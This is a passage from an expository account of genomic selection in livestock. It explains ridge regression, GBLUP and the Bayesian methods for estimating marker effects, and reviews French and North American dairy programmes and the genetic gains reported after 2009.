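| Conception rate | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

The French method did at least as well for every trait, and its lead was largest for fat yield and fat percentage, as expected with DGAT1 among the QTL. But both methods did far better than pedigree-based prediction, and for most traits the difference between them was small by comparison.

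In the Montbéliarde breed, where the team had only 1,170 bulls from which to estimate effects, the French method did no better than equal-weight genomic selection. Both averaged 0.50 over five traits, compared with 0.37 for the pedigree. Croiseau and colleagues suggest that the smaller population made the effects of rare haplotypes hard to estimate.

Many of the loci in these later models were not QTL in the original sense. Only 20 to 40 per trait came from mapping. The team chose several hundred others with the elastic net, a statistical procedure that keeps markers that help to predict the trait and drops the rest, and gave each of these the same small, arbitrary share of the variation. *Fine tuning genomic evaluations in dairy cattle through SNP preselection*, a study of the same three breeds, tested whether it helped to narrow down the markers by QTL mapping before applying such methods.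 The correlations were similar with and without that step.

### From 200 loci to none in particular

In *A new Marker-Assisted BLUP genomic evaluation for French dairy breeds*, Croiseau, Baur and colleagues present the evaluation planned for spring 2015. They report that even 500 QTL per trait, well above the earlier optimum of 200, had not given the highest accuracy. They tested models with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 selected SNPs. To account for the remaining variation, they replaced the pedigree with the animals' overall similarity across a larger set of markers. The new evaluation increased reliability by 0.08 in Holsteins and by 0.10 to 0.11 in the other breeds, though some of that may be due to other changes made at the same time, such as a more accurate way of filling in missing genotypes.

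In 2016 French geneticists stopped using the QTL-based method for newly evaluated traits, and in 2022 they abandoned it altogether. Boichard and colleagues call it attractive in theory but fairly complicated to apply, because it depended on the breed and the trait. Each new combination of the two required its own search for QTL and list of markers.

France now uses a single-step evaluation, which analyses all the animals of a breed together, genotyped or not, and combines their records, pedigrees and genome-wide markers. According to Barbat, Croue and colleagues (2022), in *Du nouveau dans les évaluations génétiques bovines*, the first official results for dairy breeds appeared in March 2022. The main reason for the change was a bias in the previous system. Young bulls' evaluations tended to fall when their first daughters came into milk, because the calculation did not account for only the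 most promising calves ever having daughters. The single-step predictions were at least as accurate as the old ones and much less biased.

The team had been right to worry that associations between markers and genes would weaken. Predictions for calves are often about 20 per cent less reliable than those for animals in the reference population, even when the calves' parents belong to it, and the single-step evaluation allows for this loss. The French have responded by continually adding recent animals to the reference population, typically about a fifth of its size in each generation. The team had hoped that well-mapped QTL would make this unnecessary.

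French breeders still select on individual variants when these cause inherited defects. Geneticists add each newly discovered variant to the genotyping chip, and breeding companies use the results to choose young bulls. For 23 such defects, the frequency of the harmful variant has fallen each year by an average of 5.9 per cent of its 2016 level.

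## Predicting from all markers at once

French geneticists lengthened their list of QTL until the list hardly mattered. Meuwissen, Hayes and Goddard (2001), in *Prediction of total genetic value using genome-wide dense marker maps*, had proposed doing without one from the start. Breeders now call their method genomic selection, and it has three steps:

1. Breeders assemble a reference population, type its animals for markers across the whole genome and record their performance.
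2. From these data, geneticists estimate the effects of all the markers together, including those that seem to do very little.
3. Breeders type a newborn calf and add up the estimated effects of the marker versions it carries.

The last step is simple arithmetic:

predicted breeding value = z₁û₁ + z₂û₂ + … + zₘûₘ

Here z₁ is the number of copies the calf carries of one version of the first marker, usually given as a difference from the population average, û₁ is the estimated effect of one copy, and m is the number of markers.

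If the markers are dense enough, every QTL is in linkage disequilibrium with at least one of them, so one set of estimates serves all families and nobody has to locate a QTL or work out linkage phases. The second step is the hard one, because a SNP chip types tens of thousands of markers, while a reference population may have only a few thousand animals.

### Why least squares fails

The usual way to estimate effects is least squares, which chooses the values that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the records and the predictions. It works well when animals far outnumber effects. Suppose instead that a breeder has two cows with records and three markers, and wants to predict a calf. The genotypes and yields below are differences from the herd average:

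| Animal | Marker 1 | Marker 2 | Marker 3 | Milk yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow A | 1 | 1 | 0 | +400 kg |
| Cow B | 0 | 1 | 1 | +200 kg |
| Calf | 1 | 0 | 1 | no record |

To match the records, the effects of markers 1 and 2 must add up to 400, and those of markers 2 and 3 must add up to 200. Many sets of effects meet both conditions:

| Effects of markers 1, 2 and 3 (kg) | Cow A | Cow B | Prediction for the calf |
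|---|---|---|---|
| 400, 0, 200 | +400 | +200 | +600 |
| 200, 200, 0 | +400 | +200 | +200 |
| 0, 400, −200 | +400 | +200 | −200 |

All three sets of marker effects fit the cows' yields perfectly, so least squares gives no reason to prefer one. Other sets that fit equally well could predict any breeding value for the calf. The perfect fit is also a bad sign, because part of each cow's yield is due to feed, weather and luck, and the marker effects reproduce that part too.

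With 2,000 cows and 50,000 markers, the records leave at least 48,000 effects undetermined. To use least squares, a geneticist must first discard most of the markers. According to Hayes (2007), in *QTL Mapping, MAS, and Genomic Selection*, the 2001 paper tested each chromosome segment separately, kept the most significant ones, estimated their effects together and set all the others to zero. This brings back the Beavis effect, so the estimated effects of the segments it kept are too large on average.

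### Ridge regression

Ridge regression makes the problem solvable by penalising large effects. It minimises the sum of the squared errors plus λ (lambda) times the sum of the squared marker effects. The solution is

û = (Z′Z + λI)⁻¹Z′y

Z is a table of genotypes with one row per animal and one column per marker, Z′ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and y is the list of records. Z′y measures how strongly each marker is associated with performance on its own. Z′Z shows which markers tend to occur together, and the calculation uses it to avoid counting the same signal more than once. I is the identity matrix, so adding λI adds λ to each number on the diagonal of Z′Z.

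For the two cows, with λ set to 1, the formula amounts to three equations:

2û₁ + û₂ = 400

û₁ + 3û₂ + û₃ = 600

û₂ + 2û₃ = 200

Without λ, the coefficients 2, 3 and 2 would be 1, 2 and 1. The second equation would then be the sum of the other two and add no information. With λ there is exactly one solution, 125, 150 and 25 kg, and the calf's prediction is 125 + 25 = +150 kg. The fitted values for the cows are +275 and +175 kg instead of +400 and +200, because the method treats the rest of their lead as chance.

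Whittaker and colleagues applied ridge regression to marker-assisted selection in 2000. Hayes points out that the choice of λ is arbitrary in ordinary ridge regression, but here it can have a definite meaning. If every marker effect comes from the same normal distribution, the best value is

λ = error variance ÷ variance of the marker effects

With this value, ridge regression is the same as best linear unbiased prediction (BLUP), which breeders had long used with pedigrees. The method shrinks its estimates more when the records are noisier or the typical effect is smaller.

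Geneticists can estimate the variance of the marker effects by dividing the genetic variance of the trait among the markers. If the markers capture all the genetic variance, this gives

λ = (1 − h²)/h² × the sum of 2p(1 − p) over all markers

where h² is the heritability and p is the frequency of one version of a marker. For 50,000 markers with an average 2p(1 − p) of 0.4 and a heritability of 0.28, λ is about 51,000. Markers may miss some of the variance, however, and the course text *Genomic Selection* describes an alternative that allows for this. Geneticists set aside some of the animals, estimate the effects from the rest with several values of λ, and keep the value that best predicts the animals they set aside.

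A signal can survive a λ of 51,000 because neighbouring markers tend to pass from parent to offspring together. In a reference population of 2,000 cows, a marker unrelated to any other would keep only 1.5 per cent of its least-squares effect, but a block of 45 markers that were always inherited together would keep about 41 per cent, divided among the 45. Because neighbouring markers share an effect in this way, a single marker's estimate reveals little about the gene behind it.

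Shizhong Xu concluded in 2003 that ridge regression was not a viable way to map QTL with markers across the whole genome, because it treats all loci alike when many have negligible effects. Hayes replies that it may still predict breeding values reasonably well, because each breeding value is a sum of effects over many segments. A breeder who only wants the sum does not need to know how the method divides an effect among neighbouring markers.

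### What a threshold throws away

Suppose a trait depends on 1,000 independent chromosome segments whose true effects follow a normal distribution around zero. A study estimates each effect with a standard error equal to the standard deviation of the true effects. If geneticists keep only estimates larger than three standard errors, about 34 segments pass. Predictions based on those 34 have an expected accuracy of about 0.33, compared with 0.71 for predictions based on all 1,000.

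Most of the other 966 segments have estimates that nobody would publish. Yet about three-quarters of all the estimates in this example have the right sign. When a breeder adds up hundreds of them, the errors partly cancel while the real effects accumulate. The threshold protects geneticists from reporting a QTL that does not exist, but breeders lose more by leaving out hundreds of small real effects than by including some false ones. This helps explain why the French predictions improved when the team lowered its threshold.

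In this example, the right amount of shrinkage halves every estimate. This corrects the size of the predictions but leaves the ranking of the animals unchanged. Without shrinkage, calves with a prediction of +200 kg would on average have a true breeding value of +100 kg. Geneticists also need shrinkage to estimate all the effects together when markers outnumber animals.

### The same prediction from relatedness

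The breeder in the small example could have reached +150 kg without estimating any marker effects. To measure how similar two animals are, multiply their genotypes marker by marker and add up the results. Each cow's similarity to herself is 2, the two cows' similarity to each other is 1, and the calf's similarity to each cow is 1. The next step is to find a weight for each cow, again with λ = 1:

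3a + b = 400

a + 3b = 200

The weights are 125 for cow A and 25 for cow B. Multiplying them by the calf's similarity to each cow gives 1 × 125 + 1 × 25 = +150 kg, as before. This works for any set of genotypes, because the ridge solution can take a second form:

û = (Z′Z + λI)⁻¹Z′y = Z′(ZZ′ + λI)⁻¹y

ZZ′ is a table of similarities between animals. Geneticists call the rescaled table the genomic relationship matrix, and the method based on it GBLUP. GBLUP needs one equation per animal instead of one per marker, so 2,000 cows with 50,000 markers need 2,000 equations. Breeding organisations also found it easy to adopt. *Genomic Selection* notes that they may only have to replace the pedigree relationships in their existing evaluation with genomic ones.

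Markers measure how much DNA relatives actually share, whereas a pedigree gives only the average for their relationship. In a species with 30 chromosomes of 100 centimorgans each, roughly as in cattle, full siblings share 50 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Goddard, Hayes and Meuwissen, in *Genomic selection in livestock populations*, explain that these differences make the prediction possible. A calf without records can have a different prediction from its full brother because it shares more DNA with some of their recorded siblings than with others. If all the candidates were equally related to the animals with records, they would receive the same prediction.

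The differences are small, so geneticists need many markers to measure them. Goddard and colleagues give an approximate formula for how much true relationships vary around those expected from the pedigree:

variance = ln(2NₑL) ÷ (2NₑLc)

Nₑ is the effective population size, L is the average length of a chromosome in units of 100 centimorgans, and c is the number of chromosomes. For Holsteins, with an Nₑ of 100, an L of 1 and 30 chromosomes, the standard deviation of true relationships is about 3 percentage points. The variance of the measurement error is one divided by the number of markers, so 50,000 markers give a standard error of about 0.45 points, which is small enough to measure these differences. In a population with the same chromosomes but an effective size of 10,000, the standard deviation would be only 0.4 points, about as large as the error. Goddard and colleagues report that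 even 600,000 markers captured only about half the known genetic variance in human height, and this is one reason why.

The same quantities indicate how many records breeders need. The reciprocal of the variance above is roughly the number of chromosome segments that behave independently, about 1,100 in Holsteins. If the markers capture all the genetic variance, the expected accuracy is

accuracy = √[n ÷ (n + s/h²)]

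where n is the number of animals in the reference population and s is the number of independent segments. With 2,000 cows and a heritability of 0.28, this comes to 0.58. With 2,000 progeny-tested bulls, whose daughter averages have a reliability of about 0.88, it comes to 0.78. Goddard and colleagues caution that geneticists have not settled the best value of s, so these figures are only a guide. But they suggest why dairy breeders were well placed to use the method. After decades of progeny testing, they already had thousands of bulls with very accurate records.

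### Letting some effects be large

Ridge regression assumes that all marker effects come from one normal distribution, in which very large effects are extremely rare. It therefore shrinks the estimated effects of markers around DGAT1 as severely as those of any other markers. Meuwissen and colleagues also tried two Bayesian methods, which start from a prior, an explicit assumption about how effects are distributed, and update it with the data.

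In BayesA, each chromosome segment has its own variance. If a segment appears to have a large effect, its variance can be large too, and the method shrinks the estimate less. This amounts to assuming that effects across all segments follow a t distribution, which allows more large effects than a normal distribution does. BayesA gives every segment some effect, while BayesB also allows a segment to have none, as one would expect if most segments contain no QTL.

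A simplified version shows how differently such a prior treats weak and strong evidence. Suppose 95 per cent of segments have no effect, and the effects of the other 5 per cent follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3. A study estimates each effect with a standard error of 0.1. Equal shrinkage, set to the same total variance, keeps 31 per cent of every estimate, while the Bayesian result depends on the size of the estimate:

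| Least-squares estimate | After equal shrinkage | After Bayesian shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.45 |

The Bayesian method reduces an estimate of 0.1, which is probably noise, almost to zero, but keeps nine-tenths of an estimate of 0.5, which is almost certainly real. A significance threshold also separates small estimates from large ones, but it either keeps an estimate whole or drops it. The Bayesian method shrinks every estimate, by a proportion that falls gradually as the estimates get larger.

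The Bayesian methods need more computing than ridge regression, which geneticists can fit by solving one set of equations. BayesA has no such direct solution, so they use Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly draws a plausible value for each effect given the current values of all the others. After many rounds, they average the draws. BayesB needs a further sampling step, because otherwise a segment could never switch between having an effect and having none.

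### The simulation of 2001

Nobody had the data to test these methods on real animals, so Meuwissen and colleagues simulated a population with an effective size of 100. Its genome was 1,000 centimorgans long, a third the length of the cattle genome, with a marker every centimorgan. They combined the markers around each 1-centimorgan segment into haplotypes and estimated a separate effect for each haplotype, roughly 50 per segment and about 50,000 in total.

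They estimated these effects from up to 2,200 animals with records, then predicted the breeding values of the next generation from markers alone. Hayes gives these results, which are averages over five repeats for the largest reference population:

| Method | Accuracy, 500 records | Accuracy, 1,000 records | Accuracy, 2,200 records | True difference for every 100 units predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
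| Least squares, largest effects only | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 29 |
| BLUP, equal shrinkage | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 90 |
| BayesA | – | – | 0.80 | 83 |
| BayesB | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 95 |

The largest improvement came from using all the segments. Equal shrinkage with only 500 records was far more accurate than least squares with 2,200. Least squares also exaggerated the differences between animals, as the last column shows. When it predicted that one animal was 100 units better than another, the true difference averaged only 29.

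The accuracy of 0.32 makes marker-assisted selection look worse than it was in practice. The simulated predictions had no pedigree component, whereas breeders who used mapped QTL combined them with the pedigree, as in the French programme. A calf's pedigree alone often gives dairy breeders an accuracy of about 0.55. The simulation still shows how much information geneticists lose if they estimate effects only for segments that pass a test.

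BayesB's advantage over equal shrinkage also depends on the simulated trait. Meuwissen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of equal variances was "far from true" in their simulation. They based the Bayesian priors on Hayes and Goddard's estimated distribution of QTL effects, which has a few large effects and many small ones. BayesB also allowed for segments without any QTL. The priors did not have to be exactly right, since BayesA also did better than equal shrinkage even though it gave every segment an effect. But the Bayesian methods would have had a smaller advantage for a trait with many more QTL.

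*Different models of genetic variation and their effect on genomic evaluation* tests this directly. It compares the methods on simulated traits with different numbers of QTL, using 60,000 markers each time:

| Number of QTL | BayesB | GBLUP | Pedigree BLUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Infinitesimal model | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.46 |

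The accuracy of GBLUP hardly changes with the number of QTL, because it depends on how well the markers measure relationships. BayesB is much more accurate than GBLUP when there are 100 QTL but has no advantage when there are 10,000.

Real dairy traits mostly resemble the lower rows. *Genomic Selection* describes a test on 1,800 bulls typed for 39,000 markers. Geneticists predicted the youngest bulls' breeding values from data on the older ones and compared the predictions with progeny-test results. For protein yield, fat yield and protein percentage, equal shrinkage and two Bayesian methods gave correlations within 0.03 of one another. For fat percentage, the correlation was 0.65 with equal shrinkage and 0.72 and 0.74 with the Bayesian methods, probably because of DGAT1.

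Meuwissen and colleagues also tested how long the estimates would stay accurate by using the BayesB effects from the original reference population to predict five further generations, without adding any records. Accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.80 in the first generation and to 0.72 by the fifth, as exchanges between chromosomes separated markers from QTL. *Genomic Selection* concludes that, with that much linkage disequilibrium, breeders should re-estimate the effects about every three generations.

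### Earlier versions of the idea

Lande and Thompson's molecular score added up marker effects in 1990, and two later papers came even closer to genomic selection. In *Effect of total allelic relationship on accuracy of evaluation and response to selection*, Nejati-Javaremi, Smith and Gibson (1997) replaced pedigree relationships with the animals' actual similarity at the genes that affect a trait. In their simulations, this made predicted breeding values more accurate, whether parents were selected or chosen at random. GBLUP uses the same reasoning, but it measures similarity at markers spread over the genome, while their measure requires breeders to know all the relevant genes.

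Haley and Visscher (1998), in *Strategies to utilize marker-quantitative trait loci associations*, suggested that cheap, dense markers could let breeders move to "total genomic selection", in which a single model would give each region of the genome the right weight. They expected that breeders would still need good trait records. Johnsson credits them with using the term "genomic selection" and with recognising that markers measure realised relatedness. In his account, the idea developed gradually, and the 2001 paper stands out because it gave a complete method and tested it in simulation.

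### Waiting for cheap genotyping

The method was of little practical use in 2001. Much of the research on marker-assisted selection at the time aimed to reduce the cost of genotyping, but this method required far more genotyping. Hayes later told Genes to Genomes, a blog of the Genetics Society of America, that the paper "really sat in the cupboard" until the technology arrived.

Real cattle also needed denser markers than the simulated population. Geneticists measure linkage disequilibrium between two markers by r², the share of the variation at one marker that the other accounts for. Neighbouring markers in the 2001 simulation had an r² of about 0.2. In a later simulation by Calus and colleagues, prediction accuracy was 0.82 at that level but 0.68 when r² was 0.1. Holsteins reach an average r² of 0.2 only when markers are about 100,000 DNA letters apart, roughly a tenth of the spacing in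 the 2001 simulation. The cattle genome has about three billion letters, so breeders would need about 30,000 markers.

At Kinghorn's price for testing a calf, typing 30,000 markers would have cost at least $72,000 per animal, or about $160 million for a reference population of 2,200. Genome sequencing then uncovered large numbers of single-letter differences, and SNP chips could type thousands of them in one test. By 2007, according to Hayes, typing a marker cost as little as one US cent. At that price, 30,000 markers would cost $300 per animal, or $660,000 for the same reference population. By the end of the decade, laboratories could buy SNP chips for the major livestock species.

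## The adoption of genome-wide prediction from 2009 and its measured gains

Illumina's BovineSNP50, the first commercial SNP chip for cattle, came out in 2007 and typed about 54,000 positions, according to *The Effect of Genomics* by the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding (CDCB). CDCB is the non-profit that now calculates breeding values for US dairy cattle. To make predictions, breeders also needed a reference population, and samples from much of it were already in frozen storage.

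### Stored semen and shared records

Artificial insemination companies in the United States routinely gave semen from young bulls entering progeny tests to the Cooperative Dairy DNA Repository, at a US Department of Agriculture (USDA) laboratory in Maryland. Researchers had presented the repository in 1999 as a resource for finding QTL, but it suited genomic selection just as well. VanRaden, Van Tassell and colleagues (2009) used it as their main source of DNA for 5,335 bulls in *Reliability of genomic predictions for North American Holstein bulls*. These bulls had an average of 1,949 daughters each, so by genotyping a few thousand semen samples the team could draw on the records of more than ten million cows.

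National evaluation centres had already condensed those cows' records into a breeding value for each bull, so nobody had to analyse the records again. Interbull, an international centre in Sweden, converted foreign evaluations to the US scale. VanRaden and Wiggans (2009) report in *Changes to evaluation system* that USDA estimated marker effects that April using the month's conventional evaluations for US bulls and January's international evaluations for foreign ones.

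The United States shared all its genotypes with Canada from the start and now also exchanges Holstein genotypes with Italy, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Germany. *Genome to Phenome*, a USDA research plan, attributes the speed of adoption to a network of government scientists, universities, breeding companies and breed associations that had agreed on the goal of selecting young animals more accurately.

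Laboratories genotyped the first US dairy sires in 2008, and in April of that year USDA sent unofficial predictions to the animals' owners. *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* (Wiggans and Carrillo, 2022) reports that the first official genomic evaluations, for Holsteins and Jerseys, followed in January 2009. They covered more than 2,000 Holstein bulls that had no daughters yet, according to Hoard's Dairyman (2012). Brown Swiss evaluations followed later in 2009. Johnsson's date of 2007 for the US programme is actually the year of the genotyping chip.

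### The test on North American Holsteins

Before the official release, VanRaden and colleagues tested the predictions on past data. They estimated marker effects from 3,576 bulls born between 1952 and 1998, using only the evaluations those bulls had in August 2003. They then predicted the genetic merit of 1,759 bulls born from 1999 to 2002 and compared the predictions with the performance of the bulls' daughters up to 2008.

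The team had considered typing only bulls with extremely good or bad evaluations, which would have made genes of large effect easier to find. They decided against it because a more representative sample would give a more realistic estimate of the accuracy breeders could expect. After dropping markers that hardly varied in Holsteins or duplicated others, they had 38,416 left. Their final predictions combined the marker effects with the parent average, the usual pedigree-based prediction for a calf, because the parent average included information from untyped relatives.

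The table gives the reliabilities for some of the 27 traits. The last column shows how many daughters with records would have added as much information as the markers did:

| Trait | Heritability | Reliability, parent average | Reliability with markers | Gain in daughters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net merit | 0.20 | 30% | 53% | 12 |
| Milk yield | 0.30 | 35% | 58% | 10 |
| Fat yield | 0.30 | 35% | 68% | 18 |
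| Fat percentage | 0.50 | 35% | 78% | 19 |
| Productive life | 0.08 | 27% | 45% | 21 |
| Daughter pregnancy rate | 0.04 | 25% | 41% | 35 |
| Sire calving ease | 0.09 | 27% | 35% | 8 |
| Average of all 27 traits | 0.25 | 27% | 50% | 11 |

Net merit is an index that combines many traits into an expected lifetime profit in dollars. Daughter pregnancy rate measures fertility. The reliability of its predictions rose by only 16 points, but breeders would have needed records from 35 daughters to gain as much, because one cow's record provides very little information about such a weakly heritable trait.

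The team corrected these reliabilities in two ways. They allowed for chance variation in daughters' performance, as with the French bulls, and for breeders having tested only the sons of outstanding parents. Such bulls have similar parent averages, so the parent average predicts the differences between them poorly. For net merit, its observed reliability was 14 per cent, compared with the published 30. The team added the 16-point difference to the reliabilities of both predictions. Without this second correction, the markers would have raised reliability from 14 to 37 per cent, the same gain of 23 points.

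VanRaden and colleagues found an average reliability of 50 per cent, whereas theory had predicted 63 per cent. They suggest that the gap arose partly because the causal variants lie between the markers, while their model placed all effects at the markers.

A model that allowed some markers to have large effects had an average reliability of 50 per cent, barely above the 49 per cent for a model that treated all markers alike. Most of the gain was in fat and protein percentage. The largest estimated effects for fat percentage were next to DGAT1. For most other traits the effects were spread over all the chromosomes, with only a few regions standing out.

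The markers worked well partly because Holsteins are closely related. Many of the bulls shared DNA from a few popular ancestors four to ten generations back, such as Round Oak Rag Apple Elevation and Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief. The shared pieces were typically a tenth to a quarter of a chromosome long, and a few hundred markers per chromosome were enough to track them. VanRaden and colleagues warned that the same marker effects could predict much less accurately in unrelated populations.

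### Younger parents and faster progress

Breeders soon began using young bulls based on these predictions. By 2021, bulls with no milking daughters accounted for 71 per cent of artificial inseminations in US dairy herds. García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals*, measured the consequences in US Holsteins after seven years. The average age of a bull's sire when the bull was born had fallen from about seven years to less than two and a half, and the average age of his dam had fallen from about four years to nearly two and a half.

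Annual genetic gain rose by 50 to 100 per cent for milk, fat and protein yield. It rose to three to four times its earlier rate for fertility, productive life and somatic cell score (an indicator of udder infection). These last three traits have low heritability, and their genetic trends had been close to zero before genomic selection.

Many of the same researchers later published figures for net merit by selection path. Ruiz-López, García-Ruiz and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Genomic Selection on Genetic Gain of Net Merit*, give the generation intervals and the selection differentials, which are the amounts by which the chosen parents' predicted breeding values exceeded the average of comparable animals born in the same year. The periods refer to the years in which the offspring were born:

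| Holstein parents | Interval, 2001–05 (years) | Interval, 2006–10 | Interval, 2011–16 | Differential, 2001–05 | Differential, 2006–10 | Differential, 2011–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sires of bulls | 6.8 | 6.6 | 3.1 | $242 | $370 | $521 |
| Sires of cows | 6.7 | 6.7 | 5.3 | $183 | $256 | $387 |
| Dams of bulls | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.0 | $123 | $192 | $350 |
| Dams of cows | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.5 | $28 | $27 | $32 |
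| Total | 21.6 | 21.0 | 14.9 | $576 | $845 | $1,290 |

The expected annual gain, calculated as Schaeffer did by dividing the total differential by the total interval, is $27 in the first period, $40 in the second and $87 in the third. The figures for the dams of cows hardly changed, because farmers need most of their heifers as replacements, so they can't be very selective.

Genetic gain accelerated similarly in Canadian Holsteins. Canadian Dairy Network (2017) compares 2004 to 2009, the five years before genomics, with 2011 to 2016. Genetic gain over five years rose from 355 to 603 kg for milk, from 14.0 to 29.8 kg for fat and from 11.8 to 24.0 kg for protein.

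These trends are in predicted breeding values, and the predictions could be biased. Wiggans and Carrillo note that the US system first calculates conventional evaluations without genomic data, which can cause the same kind of bias as in France before 2022. The newest comparison should suffer less from this problem, because it concerns cows that were old enough to have milk records of their own. Every five years the evaluation centre compares cows born five years apart. USDA published the figures for cows born in 2000 and 2005, before genomic selection, and CDCB's *Genetic Base Change Resources* (2025) has those for cows born in 2015 and 2020. Both use transmitting abilities, which are half of breeding values. The table doubles them and converts pounds to kilograms:

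| Rise in average breeding value over five years | Holstein, 2000–05 | Holstein, 2015–20 | Jersey, 2000–05 | Jersey, 2015–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (kg) | 378 | 682 | 293 | 322 |
| Fat (kg) | 13.6 | 39.9 | 15.4 | 14.5 |
| Protein (kg) | 12.7 | 26.3 | 10.9 | 12.7 |
| Productive life (months) | 1.2 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

The recent figures do not yet include adjustments for inbreeding and crossbreeding. Even so, Holsteins clearly improved much faster than before. Their gains in fat nearly tripled, and their gains in productive life nearly quadrupled. In Jerseys, productive life improved twice as fast, but gains in yield hardly changed.

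Genotyping began as a test for a few thousand bulls and is now routine for heifers. CDCB's *National Cooperator Database* reports 13 million genotyped animals in June 2026, after an increase of nearly two million in 2025. About 93 per cent are female. CDCB's *Activity Report* (2025) states that 10.7 million genotypes were usable in the August 2025 evaluations.

Breeders can now also select for traits that few farms could ever record. The same evaluations used only 11,600 records of residual feed intake, or how much more or less a cow eats than expected for her size and production. CDCB estimates marker effects from those records and applies them to every genotyped animal.

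Increased inbreeding is a known drawback of faster turnover. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* found that inbreeding in North American Holsteins rose from 12 to 15 per cent between 2011 and 2016.

### Pigs and poultry

Pig and poultry breeders had less time to save than dairy breeders. In *Genomic selection needs to be carefully assessed to meet specific requirements*, Jonas and de Koning (2015) put the generation interval at 2 to 2.5 years in pigs, compared with more than five in dairy cattle. In chickens it was about 12 months, and geneticists thought genomic selection might reduce it to six months.

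In pigs and chickens, the main benefit was accuracy. According to Johnsson, genomic data made selection 50 per cent more accurate for several traits in pigs, and 20 to more than 50 per cent more accurate in laying hens and meat chickens. If generation interval and selection intensity stay the same, genetic gain should rise by the same percentage. A 50 per cent increase in accuracy is large enough to raise reliability, which is the square of accuracy, from 0.20 to 0.45.

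Adoption took longer in pigs and poultry than in dairy cattle. Dekkers explains that pig and poultry breeders had no comparable store of sires with very accurate progeny records, which made it harder to assemble a good reference population. The cost of genotyping was also a bigger obstacle, because a single boar or cockerel is worth much less than a leading dairy bull whose semen sells in several countries.

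Crossbreeding was another problem, because companies select within purebred lines but most farmers raise crosses between them, and the best purebred parents do not always have the best crossbred offspring. Jonas and de Koning mention that one large pig company announced in 2014 that it was using genomic selection for crossbred performance, but did not disclose the method or its accuracy. The evidence for pigs and poultry is therefore mainly of improved accuracy, whereas dairy organisations have also published decades of genetic trends.

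### How much credit the method deserves

Breeders got cheap chips, larger data sets and much younger sires within a few years, so faster genetic improvement after 2009 does not show how much the prediction method contributed. The comparisons by VanRaden and colleagues are more informative because they hold most of the data fixed. For the same 1,759 bulls, the parent average explained 11 per cent of the variation in daughters' net merit, and adding genomic predictions raised this to 28 per cent. The parent average alone explained less even though it drew on performance records from the whole population, while the marker effects were estimated only from the genotyped bulls.

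The team also repeated the test with fewer markers. With 9,604 markers instead of 38,416, the predictions still explained 25 per cent of the variation in net merit. Across nine traits, a quarter of the markers gave about 80 per cent of the full benefit. The number of reference bulls mattered much more:

| Reference bulls | Variation explained by parent average | Variation explained with markers | Gain |
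|---|---|---|---|
| 1,151 | 8% | 12% | 4 points |
| 2,130 | 8% | 17% | 9 points |
| 2,609 | 8% | 21% | 13 points |
| 3,576 | 11% | 28% | 17 points |

The team also predicted different bulls in each row, and the first two groups had only about 250 bulls each, so the individual gains are uncertain. But the increase is large and nearly linear. With a third of the reference bulls, breeders would have had about a quarter of the benefit from the same chip and equations.

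The choice of whole-genome method made little difference for most traits in either the North American or the French comparison. A large part of the gains therefore came from the decades of progeny testing that had produced the reference bulls.

The effects of better prediction and faster generations are harder to separate, since trust in the predictions led breeders to use young bulls. Wiggans and Carrillo attribute the doubling of genetic gain mainly to the shorter generation interval. In the net merit figures, the two contributions look more equal. Annual gain would have risen from $40 to $57 if only the intervals had changed after 2006–10, and to $61 if only the selection differentials had changed.

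Genomic selection cannot explain all of the increase in the differentials. They had already grown by $269 between the first two periods, although breeders had genomic predictions only at the very end of the second. Another increase of that size would account for about 60 per cent of the later growth. The yearly gain in the average net merit of newly marketed Holstein bulls was also rising already, from $13 in 2000–04 to $40 in 2005–09, before it reached $85. The formula for net merit also changed over time, so breeders who selected well on an older version may look less successful when judged by a newer one.

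García-Ruiz and colleagues found that selection differentials for milk, fat and protein yield were fairly stable, so most of the faster progress in yield must have come from shorter generations. Progress in fertility and longevity tripled or quadrupled, which shorter generations alone could not explain. Breeders must also have chosen better parents for those traits, both because the predictions improved and because breeders gave the traits more weight.

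Breeders could in principle have used young bulls without any markers, as Nicholas and Smith had proposed in 1983. Schaeffer's table allows a rough estimate of what that would have achieved. Suppose breeders replaced both groups of sires with two-year-old bulls and left everything else unchanged. The observed reliabilities for net merit, 14 per cent from the pedigree and 37 per cent with markers, correspond to accuracies of 0.37 and 0.61:

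| Scheme | Sum of intensity × accuracy | Sum of intervals (years) | Gain per year (genetic standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progeny-tested sires | 4.68 | 24 | 0.20 |
| Young sires, pedigree only | 2.88 | 12 | 0.24 |
| Young sires, with markers | 3.69 | 12 | 0.31 |

In this example, about 40 per cent of the improvement comes from using younger sires and the rest from predicting their breeding values better. The estimate for pedigree selection is probably too favourable, because breeders can't tell full brothers apart by pedigree and would find it harder to be as selective. The total improvement is close to what VanRaden (2008) forecast before the official release. He expected gain to rise from 0.23 to 0.37 standard deviations a year, because the generation interval would fall by more than the accuracy.

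That trade-off is visible in France. Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain*, found that annual gain rose by 33 per cent in Holstein bulls, 50 per cent in Montbéliarde and 71 per cent in Normande, while generation intervals fell by factors of 2, 1.7 and 1.9 respectively. Halving the interval would have doubled annual gain in Holsteins if gain per generation had stayed the same. Annual gain rose by only a third, so gain per generation fell by about a third. It fell by about a tenth in the other two breeds.

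American Brown Swiss breeders had the same chip and method from 2009, but a far smaller population. Their annual gain in net merit rose only from $23 to $28, compared with a rise from $40 to $87 for Holsteins by the same calculation. Brown Swiss breeders also continued to use older bulls, and the average age of their sires of bulls fell only from 7.9 to 5.9 years.

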